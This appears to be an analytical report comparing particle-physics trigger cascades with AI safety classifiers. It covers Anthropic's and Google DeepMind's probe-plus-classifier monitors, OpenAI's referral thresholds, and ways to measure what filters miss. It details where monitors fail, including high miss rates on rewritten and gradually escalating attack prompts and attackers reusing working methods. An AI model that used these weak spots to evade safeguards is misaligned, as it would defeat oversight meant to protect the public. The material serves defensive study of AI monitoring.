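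The idea is still useful because a review can prevent much more harm in some cases than in others. Suppose one flag has a 20% chance of being real, but the user already has the answer and the account is closed, so a review could prevent only 5% of the harm. Another flag has a 4% chance of being real, but the user is still asking questions, so a review could prevent half of the harm. If the harms are equally grave and the reviews take equally long, the second flag is worth twice as much to review, although it is only one-fifth as likely to be real.

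### When to tell the police

For some flags, someone must also decide whether to tell the authorities about the user. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible violence. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff read it in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk" to other people.

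Errors do more harm at each step. A needless review takes a few minutes, and a user can appeal a wrongful ban, but a wrongful referral can get an innocent person arrested. By the earlier formula, OpenAI should require a higher probability for a referral than for a ban, unless a referral also prevents proportionately more harm.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected a user's account and that human reviewers had then examined it. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025, but the case didn't meet its bar for telling the police because the company saw no "credible and imminent planning". In February 2026, the user killed eight people in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

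By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria. It no longer expected a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before it made a referral, and O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if it discovered the account today. OpenAI didn't answer when Global News asked exactly when the changes had taken effect.

The families' lawyers dispute that the old threshold explains the decision. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that the suits allege OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. The company denies this.

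According to OpenAI, the classifier flagged the material and a person read it. The miss happened at the last threshold, after human review. A more sensitive classifier would have given reviewers more to read without changing the outcome for this account. O'Leary promised to reassess the automated thresholds periodically, which could help in other cases. The attacker also had a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police had released the attacker's name.

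One terrible miss can't show where the referral threshold should be. Any miss looks avoidable afterwards, and a threshold low enough to include this account would also include others whose owners would never have hurt anyone. The important number is how many of these other accounts there would be, which corresponds to the 149 false alarms in the invented example. OpenAI could estimate it by applying the new criteria to old flags.

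Canada's AI minister has asked for something close to that. According to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, he wanted OpenAI to re-examine messages from the previous year, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told him that reassessments were already under way. Re-examining the messages would show how many more referrals the looser criteria produce. It would take longer to determine how many of those were justified, and even a justified referral prevents harm only if the police can act on it.

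OpenAI has since disclosed that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or just over two a day. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for earlier quarters and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. Child safety reports are far more common, with 126,597 in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

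A referral can have serious consequences for the person reported. Rijo describes a man in Brazil whom police arrested after OpenAI passed on conversations in which he allegedly discussed killing his son. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and ordered him to stay away from the child. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that investigators received the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. A count of referrals would include this case whether it was a prevented murder or a false alarm.

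## Does screening in stages carry over?

Both fields filter in stages because the most accurate check takes too much computing to run on everything. ATLAS's software stage uses 0.6 seconds of processor time per event, so running it on all 40 million crossings a second would take 24 million processor cores, 400 times as many as the farm has. Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every exchange with a second AI model as capable as the guarded one could double the cost of the service. Physicists and AI developers both put a filter that needs little computing in front of the one that needs more, an arrangement called a cascade.

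ATLAS also uses this idea inside its software stage. Fast algorithms run first, slower ones run only on events that pass, and processing stops as soon as an event has failed every selection. *Configuration, Performance, and Commissioning of the ATLAS b-jet Triggers* (2025) reports that the algorithms for electrons, muons, taus and photons usually examine only the regions of the detector where the hardware found a candidate.

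### What a cascade costs and catches

Let $c_1$ be the cost of running the first stage on one exchange, $c_2$ the cost of running the second, and $e$ the share of exchanges that the first stage passes up. Every exchange incurs the first cost and a share $e$ also incurs the second, so the average cost per exchange is

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2.$$

Screening in stages is cheaper than running the second stage on every exchange whenever $e < 1 - c_1/c_2$, where $e$ is the fraction of exchanges the first stage sends to the second, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs per exchange of the first and second stages. If the first stage costs a third as much as the second, screening in stages saves money as long as less than two thirds of exchanges reach the second stage. The saving can't exceed two thirds, because the first stage still runs on every exchange.

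If the system acts only on exchanges that both stages flag, its efficiency is a product:

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_1 \times \epsilon_{2|1},$$

where $\epsilon_1$ is the first stage's efficiency and $\epsilon_{2|1}$ is the share of dangerous exchanges reaching the second stage that it catches. Since $\epsilon_{2|1}$ can't exceed 1, the whole system can't catch more than the first stage passes up.

Suppose the invented service, with 100 dangerous exchanges among 10 million a day, adds a first stage that sends 1% of traffic on to the second, including 80 of the dangerous exchanges. The second stage catches 90% of those 80, or 72. A perfect second stage would catch only 80. If the developer instead loosened the first stage to send on 10% of traffic, including 98 of the dangerous exchanges, the original second stage would catch about 88, provided it did equally well on the additional ones.

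Loosening the first stage adds 900,000 second-stage checks a day, or about 56,000 for each extra catch. If a model does these checks and each costs a hundredth of a cent, an extra catch costs less than $6. If people do them and each takes five minutes, an extra catch takes more than 4,600 hours of work. The first stage can therefore be very loose only if a model, rather than a person, does the next check.

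### First-stage misses in physics

ATLAS's muon triggers show how a first stage can limit the whole system. *The ATLAS Trigger System for LHC Run 3* reports that in 2022 the hardware stage caught about 60% of muons above 25 GeV in the central part of the detector and 80% at the ends. The software kept nearly 100% of what it received, so the overall efficiencies were also about 60% and 80%, and better software could hardly have improved them. A lower threshold would not have recovered all the losses either, because the hardware's muon chambers don't cover every direction and gas leaks had disabled some of them.

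ATLAS can recover some muons that the hardware missed, but only if something else in the same event passes the hardware stage. For example, when the hardware finds one muon, the software can search the full detector for a second. Similarly, if a probe monitoring a conversation misses one dangerous passage but flags a later one, the second stage can examine the whole exchange. The user may already have read the earlier passage by then.

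LHCb dealt with its first-stage losses by replacing the first stage. The old hardware trigger used simple, local information such as energy deposits. Evans and colleagues report that its efficiency for decays into hadrons (particles made of quarks) fell as the beams grew more intense. LHCb now reads out every crossing and reconstructs particle tracks on graphics processors before rejecting anything. This takes more computation per event, but efficiency falls much less at high intensity.

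### How tight the first stages are

Anthropic's finished system uses a probe as its first stage and a separate classifier as its second. Cunningham and colleagues report the share of traffic that the probe passed up in production, which makes a comparison with ATLAS possible:

| | ATLAS | Anthropic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of all traffic passed up by the first stage | 0.25% | 5.5% |
| Share of those selected by the second stage | 3% | 0.9% |
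| Share of all traffic selected | 0.0075% | 0.05% |

ATLAS's hardware stage reduces traffic by a factor of 400, and its software stage by a factor of 33. Anthropic's probe reduces traffic by a factor of 18, and its second stage by about 110. ATLAS therefore gets the larger reduction from its cruder filter, while Anthropic gets it from the more accurate one.

ATLAS's readout limit leaves it little choice about how much its first stage passes on, but Anthropic's probe has no comparable limit. Anthropic's system adds only about 1% to the cost of running the guarded model, and nearly all of that pays for the second stage. Sending 11% of traffic to the second stage instead of 5.5% would add roughly another 1%. Sending as little as ATLAS does would save less than 1% and would probably let many more dangerous exchanges through. The developer should therefore screen in stages, as the physicists do,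 but have the first stage send a larger share of traffic to the second.

### Anthropic's four systems

Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs by their computing cost, with the oldest set to 100, and by how many serious vulnerabilities attackers found:

| System | Relative compute | Vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
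| One classifier reading both | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

We can check the compute formula against the third system. Its first stage uses about a third as much compute as its second and passes about 10% of traffic to it. With $c_2 = 1$, the total is $0.333 + 0.1 = 0.433$, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it, the same percentage that Cunningham and colleagues give.

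The formula also explains why the probe saves so much compute. If the third system's compute of 27.8 equals $0.433\,c_2$, running its second stage on all traffic would take about 64. The fourth system's second stage uses the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and receives 5.5% of traffic. If the probe adds no compute, the total is 5.5% of 64, or 3.5, which matches the table. The match is so close that the researchers may have calculated their figures this way, in which case it confirms the arithmetic but not the compute actually used.

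Ignoring the probe's computation is reasonable. The researchers estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

Staging accounts for only part of the drop from 150 to 27.8. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a threefold reduction to the newer second-stage classifier alone, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for staging. The formula suggests a factor of about 2.3 for each of the two changes. Either way, a developer who adds a small classifier in front of an existing one shouldn't expect the full fivefold reduction.

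The cheapest system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but the attack results don't show that it is the most robust. At the third system's rate, attackers would have found between one and two vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, so finding one is unremarkable. The results suggest that an eightfold cut in cost didn't badly weaken the defence. The researchers also changed the questions and the rewards for attackers between the second and third systems. Expert attackers outside the reward programme found ways to defeat the third system across all the target questions.

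### Why a probe and a classifier work well together

If a system refuses only what both stages flag, using very different detectors reduces wrongful refusals, because the detectors seldom raise the same false alarm. It can also let more dangerous exchanges through, because the detectors may miss different ones and a miss by either is enough.

Anthropic avoids part of this problem by combining the scores. For an exchange that the probe passes up, the final score is

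$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}},$$

where each $z$ is a score on a scale of log-odds, positive if the detector leans towards "harmful". If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −2, the combined score is 1.3, which still leans towards harmful. A strong score from one detector can therefore outweigh a weak one from the other.

Averaging works best when the detectors make different errors. If two scores have random errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is $\sigma^2(1+\rho)/2$. Averaging therefore reduces the variance by 5% at a correlation of 0.9 and by 25% at a correlation of 0.5.

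Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores on a set of attacks correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the small classifier stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone. Combining two classifiers helped much less, even though it took more compute.

The difference probably comes from what the detectors read, since the researchers trained them on similar data. Both classifiers are language models that have to interpret the text themselves, and they may miss the same disguised requests. The guarded model has to work out what a disguised request means in order to answer it, and the probe can read the result. Kramár and colleagues cite a study that fits this explanation, in which probes defended better than language models against requests written in cipher.

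Combining scores can't help with an exchange that the probe doesn't send to the classifier, so the probe's threshold still has to be loose.

### Two thresholds instead of one

Google DeepMind's cascade for Gemini gives the probe two thresholds. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. Only prompts in between go to a language model, whose verdict is final.

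Kramár and colleagues set the two thresholds by starting with a system that sends every prompt to the language model. They then work inwards from both ends of the probe's range, using the probe alone to classify the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring prompts. At each step they move the threshold at the end where saving a language-model call adds the least error, after smoothing the data. Sometimes the error falls, because the probe correctly classifies prompts that the language model gets wrong.

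The best cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of Flash's cost. The error bars are wide and most overlap, so the improvement in accuracy is uncertain, but the saving in cost is much clearer. The error increased when cascades sent more prompts to Flash than the best one did.

The reported share of prompts sent to Flash doesn't quite fit that cost. Kramár and colleagues give the share as 8% in their main results, which by the formula should cost about one twelfth as much as using Flash on everything. In an appendix they give it as about 3%, which should cost about one thirty-third as much. The figures could still be consistent if the prompts sent to Flash were much shorter than average, since some test prompts were close to a million tokens long. A developer whose prompts vary this much in length should count tokens rather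 than exchanges in the cost formula.

In real traffic, nearly all the saving would come from the lower threshold, because very few prompts score near the top. The upper threshold would mainly improve accuracy, by preventing the language model from overriding a very high probe score. This could matter, since Flash missed 8.6% of short attacks in the tests. But a harmless prompt with a very high score would get no second check. Sending those prompts to another model would take little extra compute, and the developer could combine the scores as Anthropic does.

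ATLAS also skips a check at very high energies. Its software normally uses a neural network to confirm that a candidate is a tau, but it loosens this requirement above 280 GeV and drops it above 440 GeV, where candidates are rare.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested cascades on the broader task of detecting conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. At a false-positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of these conversations and the best language model caught 55%. Neither caught enough to be used alone. The probe caught far more at false-positive rates of 20% to 40%, which would be too high for refusing requests but can be acceptable for a first stage.

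McKenzie and colleagues' cascade sent the language model the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the two scores. With one fine-tuned model, checking 40% of conversations worked as well as checking all of them. The formula gives a 2.5-fold saving, within the two- to threefold range they report. Cascades with weaker language models often beat both the probe and the language model alone, but adding the probe didn't improve on the strongest language model's best result.

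A developer would need to change how the cascade chooses conversations before using it on real traffic. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median score fell roughly where the probe was least certain. If only 1 in 100,000 exchanges is dangerous, the median exchange is harmless, so the cascade would use its computing on ordinary exchanges and could leave suspicious, high-scoring ones unchecked. The even mix also helps explain why the saving was so much smaller than Google DeepMind's, because real traffic contains a far larger share of easy cases.

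### Deciding later

Physicists also save resources by postponing work, and LHCb postpones the trigger decision itself. Its second stage processes data stored in a disk buffer after physicists have calibrated the detector, so it can be slower and more accurate.

*Enriching the physics program of the CMS experiment* (CMS Collaboration, 2024) describes two other methods that CMS uses. One is *parking*, which means storing the full raw data and reconstructing the particles later. In 2018, CMS parked about 3,000 events a second, on top of about 1,000 that it processed promptly. It collected around 10 billion pairs of beauty quarks this way and reconstructed them in 2019, when the accelerator was shut down and computers were available.

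*Scouting*, like the reduced records that ATLAS keeps for some searches, stores only a summary of the particles that the trigger reconstructed. *Development of the CMS detector for the CERN LHC Run 3* (2023) gives the size of a scouting record as about 13 kilobytes, compared with about 1 megabyte for a full event. In 2022, CMS recorded up to 30,000 of these summaries a second, roughly ten times its standard rate, but they took up only about 390 megabytes a second. CMS could therefore lower its thresholds so that searches with jets included events with a total jet energy of 300 GeV instead of 1,000 GeV.

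ATLAS calls its version trigger-level analysis. Mastrofrancesco's *Trigger-Object Level Analysis @ATLAS and Run 4 Upgrades* reports that ATLAS used more than 60 billion such records to search for a new particle at masses down to 375 GeV, compared with a conventional limit of about 1,000 GeV. But physicists can't fully reprocess these records if they later improve the reconstruction, because the raw data are gone.

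Parking reduces prompt computing, scouting reduces storage, and LHCb's buffer lets the second stage run while the accelerator is idle. All three start after the first stage, so parking and scouting can't recover the more than 99% of crossings that CMS's hardware discards.

### What postponed checks could do for AI review

A developer could use all three methods to review exchanges after users have received their answers. It could buffer the exchanges that the first stage passes on, then check them again with a stronger model at night, when lower demand leaves processors idle. The developer could use the results to act against an account or to find what the live classifiers had missed.

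A buffer of stored flags can help reviewers through a busy week, but only if they can catch up later, as LHCb's second stage does while the accelerator is idle. If 5,000 flags arrive every day and reviewers read 500, the backlog reaches 135,000 after 30 days and keeps growing.

Parking suits material that may become useful later. If a developer discovers a new kind of misuse, it can run a new classifier on stored conversations to find earlier cases. This requires keeping the full text, which raises privacy concerns and is impossible for customers whose data the developer has agreed not to retain.

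With scouting, a developer could record just the time, account, topic and classifier scores for a much larger share of traffic than it could store in full. These records would be enough to count suspicious requests by account or notice that a topic had suddenly become more common. Without the text, though, the developer couldn't judge a particular exchange or rescore it later with a better classifier. Scouting therefore seems better for choosing which accounts or topics to investigate than for deciding whom to ban.

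### Stopping an answer in time

None of these methods helps a classifier that has to stop dangerous text as the model writes it. A collision is over before the trigger examines it, and the stored record is just as useful a week later, but a dangerous answer can do harm as soon as the user reads it. A check the next day might lead to a ban, but only after the user has read the answer.

A developer can hold back text for a moment while a second classifier checks it. The closest equivalent in physics is the hardware stage, which has to decide on each crossing before its data are lost. A longer delay allows a better check but slows the service for everyone whose exchange the first classifier sends to the second.

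The classifier also has to judge an answer before it is complete. Each training example for Anthropic's probe had one label for the whole exchange, even though a harmful answer may open harmlessly. Ordinary training would push the probe to give that opening a high score. Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight in training to the tokens the probe scored highest. This way, the probe is penalized little for a low score on a harmless opening, but heavily for a high score anywhere in a harmless answer. They also averaged scores over 16 consecutive tokens in training so that one odd word wouldn't trigger a flag.

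Averaging delays the score's response, however, so more text may reach the user before the score crosses the threshold. In their tests on recorded attacks, the researchers counted a defence as successful if the classifier flagged the exchange at any point, which would include a flag on the last line of a recipe. They acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed.

A developer must also decide what happens if the second check crashes or runs out of time. ATLAS saves such events in a separate stream for experts to examine later. Releasing an unchecked answer would be much riskier, because an attacker could try to make the check fail. Kramár and colleagues saw something similar when they used AlphaEvolve to improve their test attacks. Their scoring initially counted a missing response as a success, and the program sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers.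 Holding the answer until the check has finished would keep attackers from getting an unchecked answer this way, but it would make some harmless users wait.

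## How can anyone know what a threshold lets through?

Reviewers can count a filter's false alarms by reading what it flagged. Misses are harder to count because they are hidden among everything the filter didn't flag, and a trigger permanently discards the events it doesn't select. Physicists can still measure many trigger efficiencies to within about 1% by finding wanted events in a way that doesn't depend on the decision they are testing.

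### Tag-and-probe

A Z boson sometimes decays into two muons. If either one sets off the trigger, ATLAS records the whole event, including the other muon, whether or not the trigger noticed it. *Performance of the ATLAS muon triggers in Run 2* (2020) explains how physicists use these pairs:

1. They select events with two oppositely charged muons whose combined mass is within 10 GeV of the Z boson's mass, 91.2 GeV.
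2. They look for a "tag", a well-isolated muon above 28 GeV that matches a particle that set off the trigger.
3. They treat the other muon as the "probe" and check whether it also matches a particle that set off the trigger.
4. They divide the number of probes that match by the total number of probes. If both muons qualify as tags, each also serves as the other's probe.

Suppose 1,000 Z bosons decay this way, and the trigger has a 70% chance of catching each muon. That is about what ATLAS's hardware stage achieved with a 20 GeV threshold in the central part of the detector. If every muon that the trigger catches qualifies as a tag, the count is:

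| Muons caught | Events | Recorded? | Probes | Probes caught |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Both | 490 | Yes | 980 | 980 |
| One | 420 | Yes | 420 | 0 |
| Neither | 90 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 1,400 | 980 |

The result is 980 out of 1,400, or 70%, which is correct even though 90 events are missing. Counting every muon in the recorded events would give 1,400 out of 1,820, or 77%. That is too high because the trigger missed both muons in each of the lost events.

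The method assumes that the trigger's chance of catching the probe doesn't depend on whether it caught the tag, which is only approximately true. The two muons usually fly off in opposite directions, and the central detector repeats the same layout 16 times around the beam, so when the tag passes through a well-covered region, the probe tends to as well. ATLAS estimates the effect by repeating the measurement without the back-to-back pairs.

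Physicists also use these measurements to correct their simulations. A simulated event comes with a full list of its particles, so physicists can calculate the efficiency for any decay, even one that nobody has observed. But the result is only as accurate as the simulated detector. To correct for this, they divide the measured efficiency by the simulated one and apply the ratio, called a scale factor, to their simulated events. In the central part of the detector in 2017, the scale factor for muons was about 0.87. Without this correction, physicists would have overestimated the trigger's efficiency there by about 15%. Z bosons don't provide enough muons above 100 GeV, so physicists checked those with events that a missing-momentum trigger had recorded. The scale factors agreed to within 0.1 percentage points.

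### Looser triggers and random samples

For photons, ATLAS often uses the bootstrap method, which starts from events that a looser trigger recorded. Physicists measure what share of the photons in those events the stricter trigger also accepts, then multiply by the looser trigger's own efficiency:

$$\epsilon_{\text{strict}} = \epsilon_{\text{strict}\mid\text{loose}} \times \epsilon_{\text{loose}}.$$

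If the looser trigger catches 98% of photons and the stricter one accepts 95% of those, the stricter trigger's efficiency is about 93%. This works if everything the stricter trigger accepts would also pass the looser one. Physicists measure the looser trigger's efficiency using events that ATLAS records at random, a few each second.

*Performance of electron and photon triggers in ATLAS during LHC Run 2* (2019) compares the bootstrap method with one that uses a purer sample of photons, from Z boson decays. Near the threshold, the bootstrap method gave slightly lower efficiencies because some of the "photons" in its sample were other particles that the trigger was less likely to accept. The two methods agreed at least 5 GeV above the threshold, the range used in most analyses.

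Physicists can also test a trigger on events recorded by another trigger that looks for something else. *Calorimeter-Based Triggers at the ATLAS Detector for Searches for Supersymmetry* (2012) describes measuring jet triggers on events that a muon trigger recorded. But events with a muon contain an unusually large share of jets from heavy quarks, so this sample has its own bias.

A zero-bias sample, made up of events recorded at random, avoids such biases but contains very few rare events. ATLAS's 26 GeV electron trigger accepts 186 events a second out of about 40 million crossings, so a random sample of a million crossings would contain about five such events.

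ATLAS gets around this with its enhanced-bias sample, about a million events used to predict trigger rates. The sample combines random events with many that passed various hardware triggers, each with its own prescale. Weighting each event by its prescale restores the true proportions. *Operation of the ATLAS Trigger System in Run 2* compares the predictions with the actual rates of 957 triggers. Most agreed within their statistical uncertainties, although a few predictions were too low. Apart from the random events, the sample contains only events that the hardware stage accepted, so it provides little information about what that stage misses.

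### When the reference wears out

Efficiency measurements can go wrong if the reference degrades. *Evolution of trigger efficiency through LHC Run 3* (2025) describes ATLAS's Minimum Bias Trigger Scintillators as the reference for many of its triggers. These are plastic counters that give off light when a charged particle crosses them, and radiation gradually damages the plastic.

In 2015, the scintillators detected almost 99% of events with a single charged particle in the measured range. By 2017, according to *Operation and performance of the ATLAS tile calorimeter in LHC Run 2* (2024), they detected only 80%, even though ATLAS had raised their voltage and halved the signal they needed to fire. They still detected about 95% of events with ten particles. *The ATLAS Experiment at the CERN Large Hadron Collider* (2023) reports that by the end of Run 2, the inner counters had lost 99% of their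 original light and the outer ones 95%. ATLAS planned more radiation-resistant replacements for Run 3, but the 2025 project again found large departures from the expected efficiency.

These ageing scintillators mostly miss quiet events, so the reference sample contains too large a share of busy ones. If they missed events at random, the sample would be smaller but the average result would be the same. Suppose half of all events are quiet and half are busy, and another trigger catches 50% of the quiet ones and 90% of the busy ones. That trigger's true efficiency is 70%. If the scintillators catch only 80% of the quiet events but all the busy ones, the trigger's measured efficiency is 72%.

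ATLAS can detect wear in its scintillators by checking them against randomly recorded events, because a random trigger has no sensor to wear out. *The ATLAS Trigger System for LHC Run 3* reports such a check.

Content classifiers are usually checked against a person's or another model's judgement of whether an exchange is dangerous. That judgement can be wrong on the same exchanges as the classifier. If reviewers don't recognise a disguised request, they will label it harmless, and the classifier's miss won't be counted. Kramár and colleagues suspect that wrong labels explain some of the errors in their own tests.

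Several of the physicists' methods have rough equivalents for AI. A developer can audit random exchanges in place of a zero-bias sample, or use a lower threshold as the looser trigger. Red-team attacks and synthetic prompts resemble simulation, because the developer knows what they contain. But AI screening has no obvious counterpart to the Z boson, a natural supply of known positives that developers could use to correct these tests to match real traffic.

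### Why a red-team result isn't an efficiency

Cunningham and colleagues report 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 red-team queries against Anthropic's older system, or about one in 53,000, and one in about 198,000 queries against the production system, after an estimated 1,736 hours of work. These rates count vulnerabilities found per query, so the second does not mean that the production system stops 99.9995% of attacks.

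The two numbers in that fraction count different things. The 198,000 are individual queries, but a high-risk vulnerability is a method of attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. An answer counts as detailed if it earns at least half the marks that a model without safeguards would earn. A method that worked on three questions wouldn't count, even though each of those answers might be dangerous.

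The queries are also not independent attempts. The testers sent about 114 an hour, so many were presumably small variations on the same idea. Once an attacker finds a method that works, the next query's chance of success is much higher than one in 198,000. The attacker can reuse the method or pass it on, and the share of dangerous requests that get through could rise sharply without any change in the classifier.

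Red-teamers also differ from the people who make dangerous requests in real traffic. They work for rewards on questions that Anthropic chose. Some real users are much less skilled, and a few may be more skilled or have more time. Nobody knows the proportions, so even a perfectly measured miss rate for red-teamers wouldn't give the miss rate for real traffic.

The discovery rates are more useful for comparing systems that people attacked in similar ways, but with so few vulnerabilities, chance could explain much of the difference. Working time may be more informative because it suggests how much effort an attack takes. The one vulnerability in the production system took 30 hours to find.

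The test on about 7,000 stored red-team exchanges comes closer to a true efficiency measurement, because it counts both the missed attacks and the total in exchanges. About 1.4% of the attacks got past Anthropic's best probe. The researchers made the test fairer by using only exchanges from testers whose work had never gone into training the classifiers. But the 1.4% applies only to that collection of attacks.

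### Five miss rates at one threshold

The miss rate of a single classifier can vary enormously between collections. Kramár and colleagues set the threshold of their selected probe once, then measured it on five sets of prompts seeking help with cyberattacks:

| Test set | Attacks missed |
|---|---:|
| Attack prompts altered with known jailbreaks | 2.4% |
| Attack requests placed in very long prompts | 3.0% |
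| Short attack prompts | 8.6% |
| Conversations that gradually become malicious | 26.3% |
| Attack prompts that a language model had rewritten | 42.5% |

The miss rate on real traffic depends on how common each kind of attack is. If 90% of attacks were short prompts and 10% were rewritten ones, the probe would miss about 12% of them. If the two kinds were equally common, it would miss about 26%. A developer who doesn't know the mix can't tell which figure is closer, even if the miss rate for each kind was measured carefully.

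The choice of test set can also change which classifier looks better. An early probe from AlphaEvolve missed 42% of the prompts with known jailbreaks, while the selected probe missed 2.4%. But the early probe missed 28% of the rewritten prompts, while the selected probe missed 42.5%.

ATLAS's hardware stage likewise catches a smaller share of muons in the central part of the detector than at the ends. Physicists can combine the two efficiencies because they know fairly well how many muons from a given decay go to each region. AI developers would have to estimate the equivalent proportions from real traffic.

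### Auditing what passes

The most direct way to measure misses in real traffic is to label a random sample of the outputs the classifier let through. This is the AI version of a zero-bias sample. It requires no assumptions about how attackers behave, but it needs a very large number of labels.

On the invented service with 10 million exchanges a day, the classifier flags 5,000 and catches 90 of the 100 dangerous ones. The other 10 are among nearly 10 million outputs that pass, so about one passed output in a million is dangerous. Auditors would have to label 3 million passed outputs to expect to find three dangerous ones. At five minutes each, this would take 250,000 hours. A team that reviewed 500 a day would need more than 16 years.

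Finding nothing is also informative, but only in a large sample. If a share $p$ of passed outputs is dangerous, the chance of finding none in $n$ random outputs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Suppose auditors label 10,000 passed outputs and find nothing dangerous. The upper bound on the share of passed outputs that are dangerous is then 3 in 10,000, which would allow about 3,000 misses a day on this service. Since the classifier catches 90 dangerous exchanges a day, its efficiency could be as low as 3%. If the auditors labeled 3 million passed outputs and still found nothing dangerous, the bound would be one in a million, or about 10 misses a day, and the efficiency would be at least about 90%.

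Even finding three misses in 3 million would leave a lot of uncertainty. The estimate would be 10 misses a day, with a 95% range of about 2 to 29, so the classifier's efficiency could be anywhere from 76% to 98%.

A language model could do most of the labelling for much less. At a hundredth of a cent per check, 3 million checks would cost $300. If the model wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless outputs, people would have to read about 3,000 false alarms to confirm three finds, which would take six days at 500 a day. That is manageable, but the audit would then rely on the model's judgement, so any dangerous output that both the classifier and the auditing model miss would go uncounted.

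A cascade makes some misses easier to find. In the looser cascade in the previous section, the first stage sent a million exchanges a day to the second stage, including 98 dangerous ones, and the second stage caught about 88. Its 10 misses are one in 100,000 of the exchanges it received, so auditors could expect to find three of them by labeling about 300,000 exchanges instead of 3 million. As in the bootstrap method, though, this measures the second stage only relative to the first. The two dangerous exchanges that the first stage missed are still among 9 million others.

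### Sampling by score

Auditors can find more misses with the same number of labels if they sample heavily just below the threshold and lightly far below it. This gives each range of scores its own prescale. *The ATLAS trigger menu for early data-taking* (Kono, 2008) describes a similar plan for jets. Low-energy jets are far more common than energetic ones, so ATLAS planned to set its jet-trigger prescales to record roughly equal numbers across energies up to 100 GeV.

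Suppose the invented service audits a month of passed outputs in three score bands. The example uses the numbers in the third column to calculate how many finds to expect, but the developer wouldn't know them.

| Score | Outputs passed | Dangerous | Prescale | Outputs reviewed | Expected finds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Just below the threshold | 150,000 | 150 | 10 | 15,000 | 15 |
| Lower | 2,850,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 2,850 | 0.09 |
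| Far below | 296,850,000 | 60 | 100,000 | 2,969 | 0.0006 |

The auditors would review about 20,800 outputs and expect to find 15 dangerous ones. A random sample of the same size would contain 0.02 on average. Each dangerous output found in the top band counts as 10, because the auditors would review one in 10 of the outputs there. Finding 15 would therefore give an estimate of 150 misses in that band, with a typical error of about 40.

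This is enough to judge whether to lower the threshold. Lowering it to include the whole top band would add 150,000 flags a month and catch about 150 more dangerous outputs, or one for every 1,000 extra flags. ATLAS similarly planned to use loose, prescaled triggers to study stricter ones before relying on them.

Sampling by score can also improve an estimate of overall efficiency if nearly all the positives have high scores. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tests this on a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages in a central bank's notes. Most of the relevant paragraphs scored above 0.9. The paper samples 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands and weights the results to match the full collection. It reports a spread of 0.014 in the efficiency estimates, compared with 0.034 for random sampling.

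The invented service is a less favourable case because 60 of its 300 monthly misses have very low scores. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) compares sampling plans by their mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth. The square root of this error is about 2,500 misses for the plan in the table, slightly worse than the 2,100 for a random sample of the same size. Both are far too large to measure a total of 300. The plan's error is large mainly because a single miss found in the lowest band would count as 100,000.

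Moving reviews to the lower bands would reduce the error, but not enough. With these numbers, the best plan for estimating the total would put almost nine tenths of the reviews in the lowest band, and its typical error would still be about 1,100. A developer should therefore use a score-based audit to decide where to move the threshold, but not to measure everything that gets through.

### Dangerous outputs with low scores

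Such an audit is least likely to find dangerous outputs that the classifier confidently scores as harmless. If the auditors find none in the lowest band, the 95% upper bound on misses there is three times the prescale, or 300,000 a month, while the true number in the example is 60.

Auditors could find some of these outputs by choosing the audit sample with a different detector. A probe and a separate classifier tend to make different errors, so auditors could concentrate on outputs that the probe scores high and the classifier scores low. They would still miss anything that both detectors score low.

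A form of tag-and-probe could reach those too. When reviewers confirm that a flagged exchange is dangerous, it becomes the tag. They then read the account's other exchanges, whatever their scores, and use any dangerous ones as probes. Suppose they read 10,000 exchanges from 50 such accounts and find 40 more that are dangerous, of which the classifier had flagged 32. The estimated efficiency is 80%, with an uncertainty of about 6 percentage points. This takes far less work than a 3-million-label audit, but reviewers still have to read a lot of private conversation.

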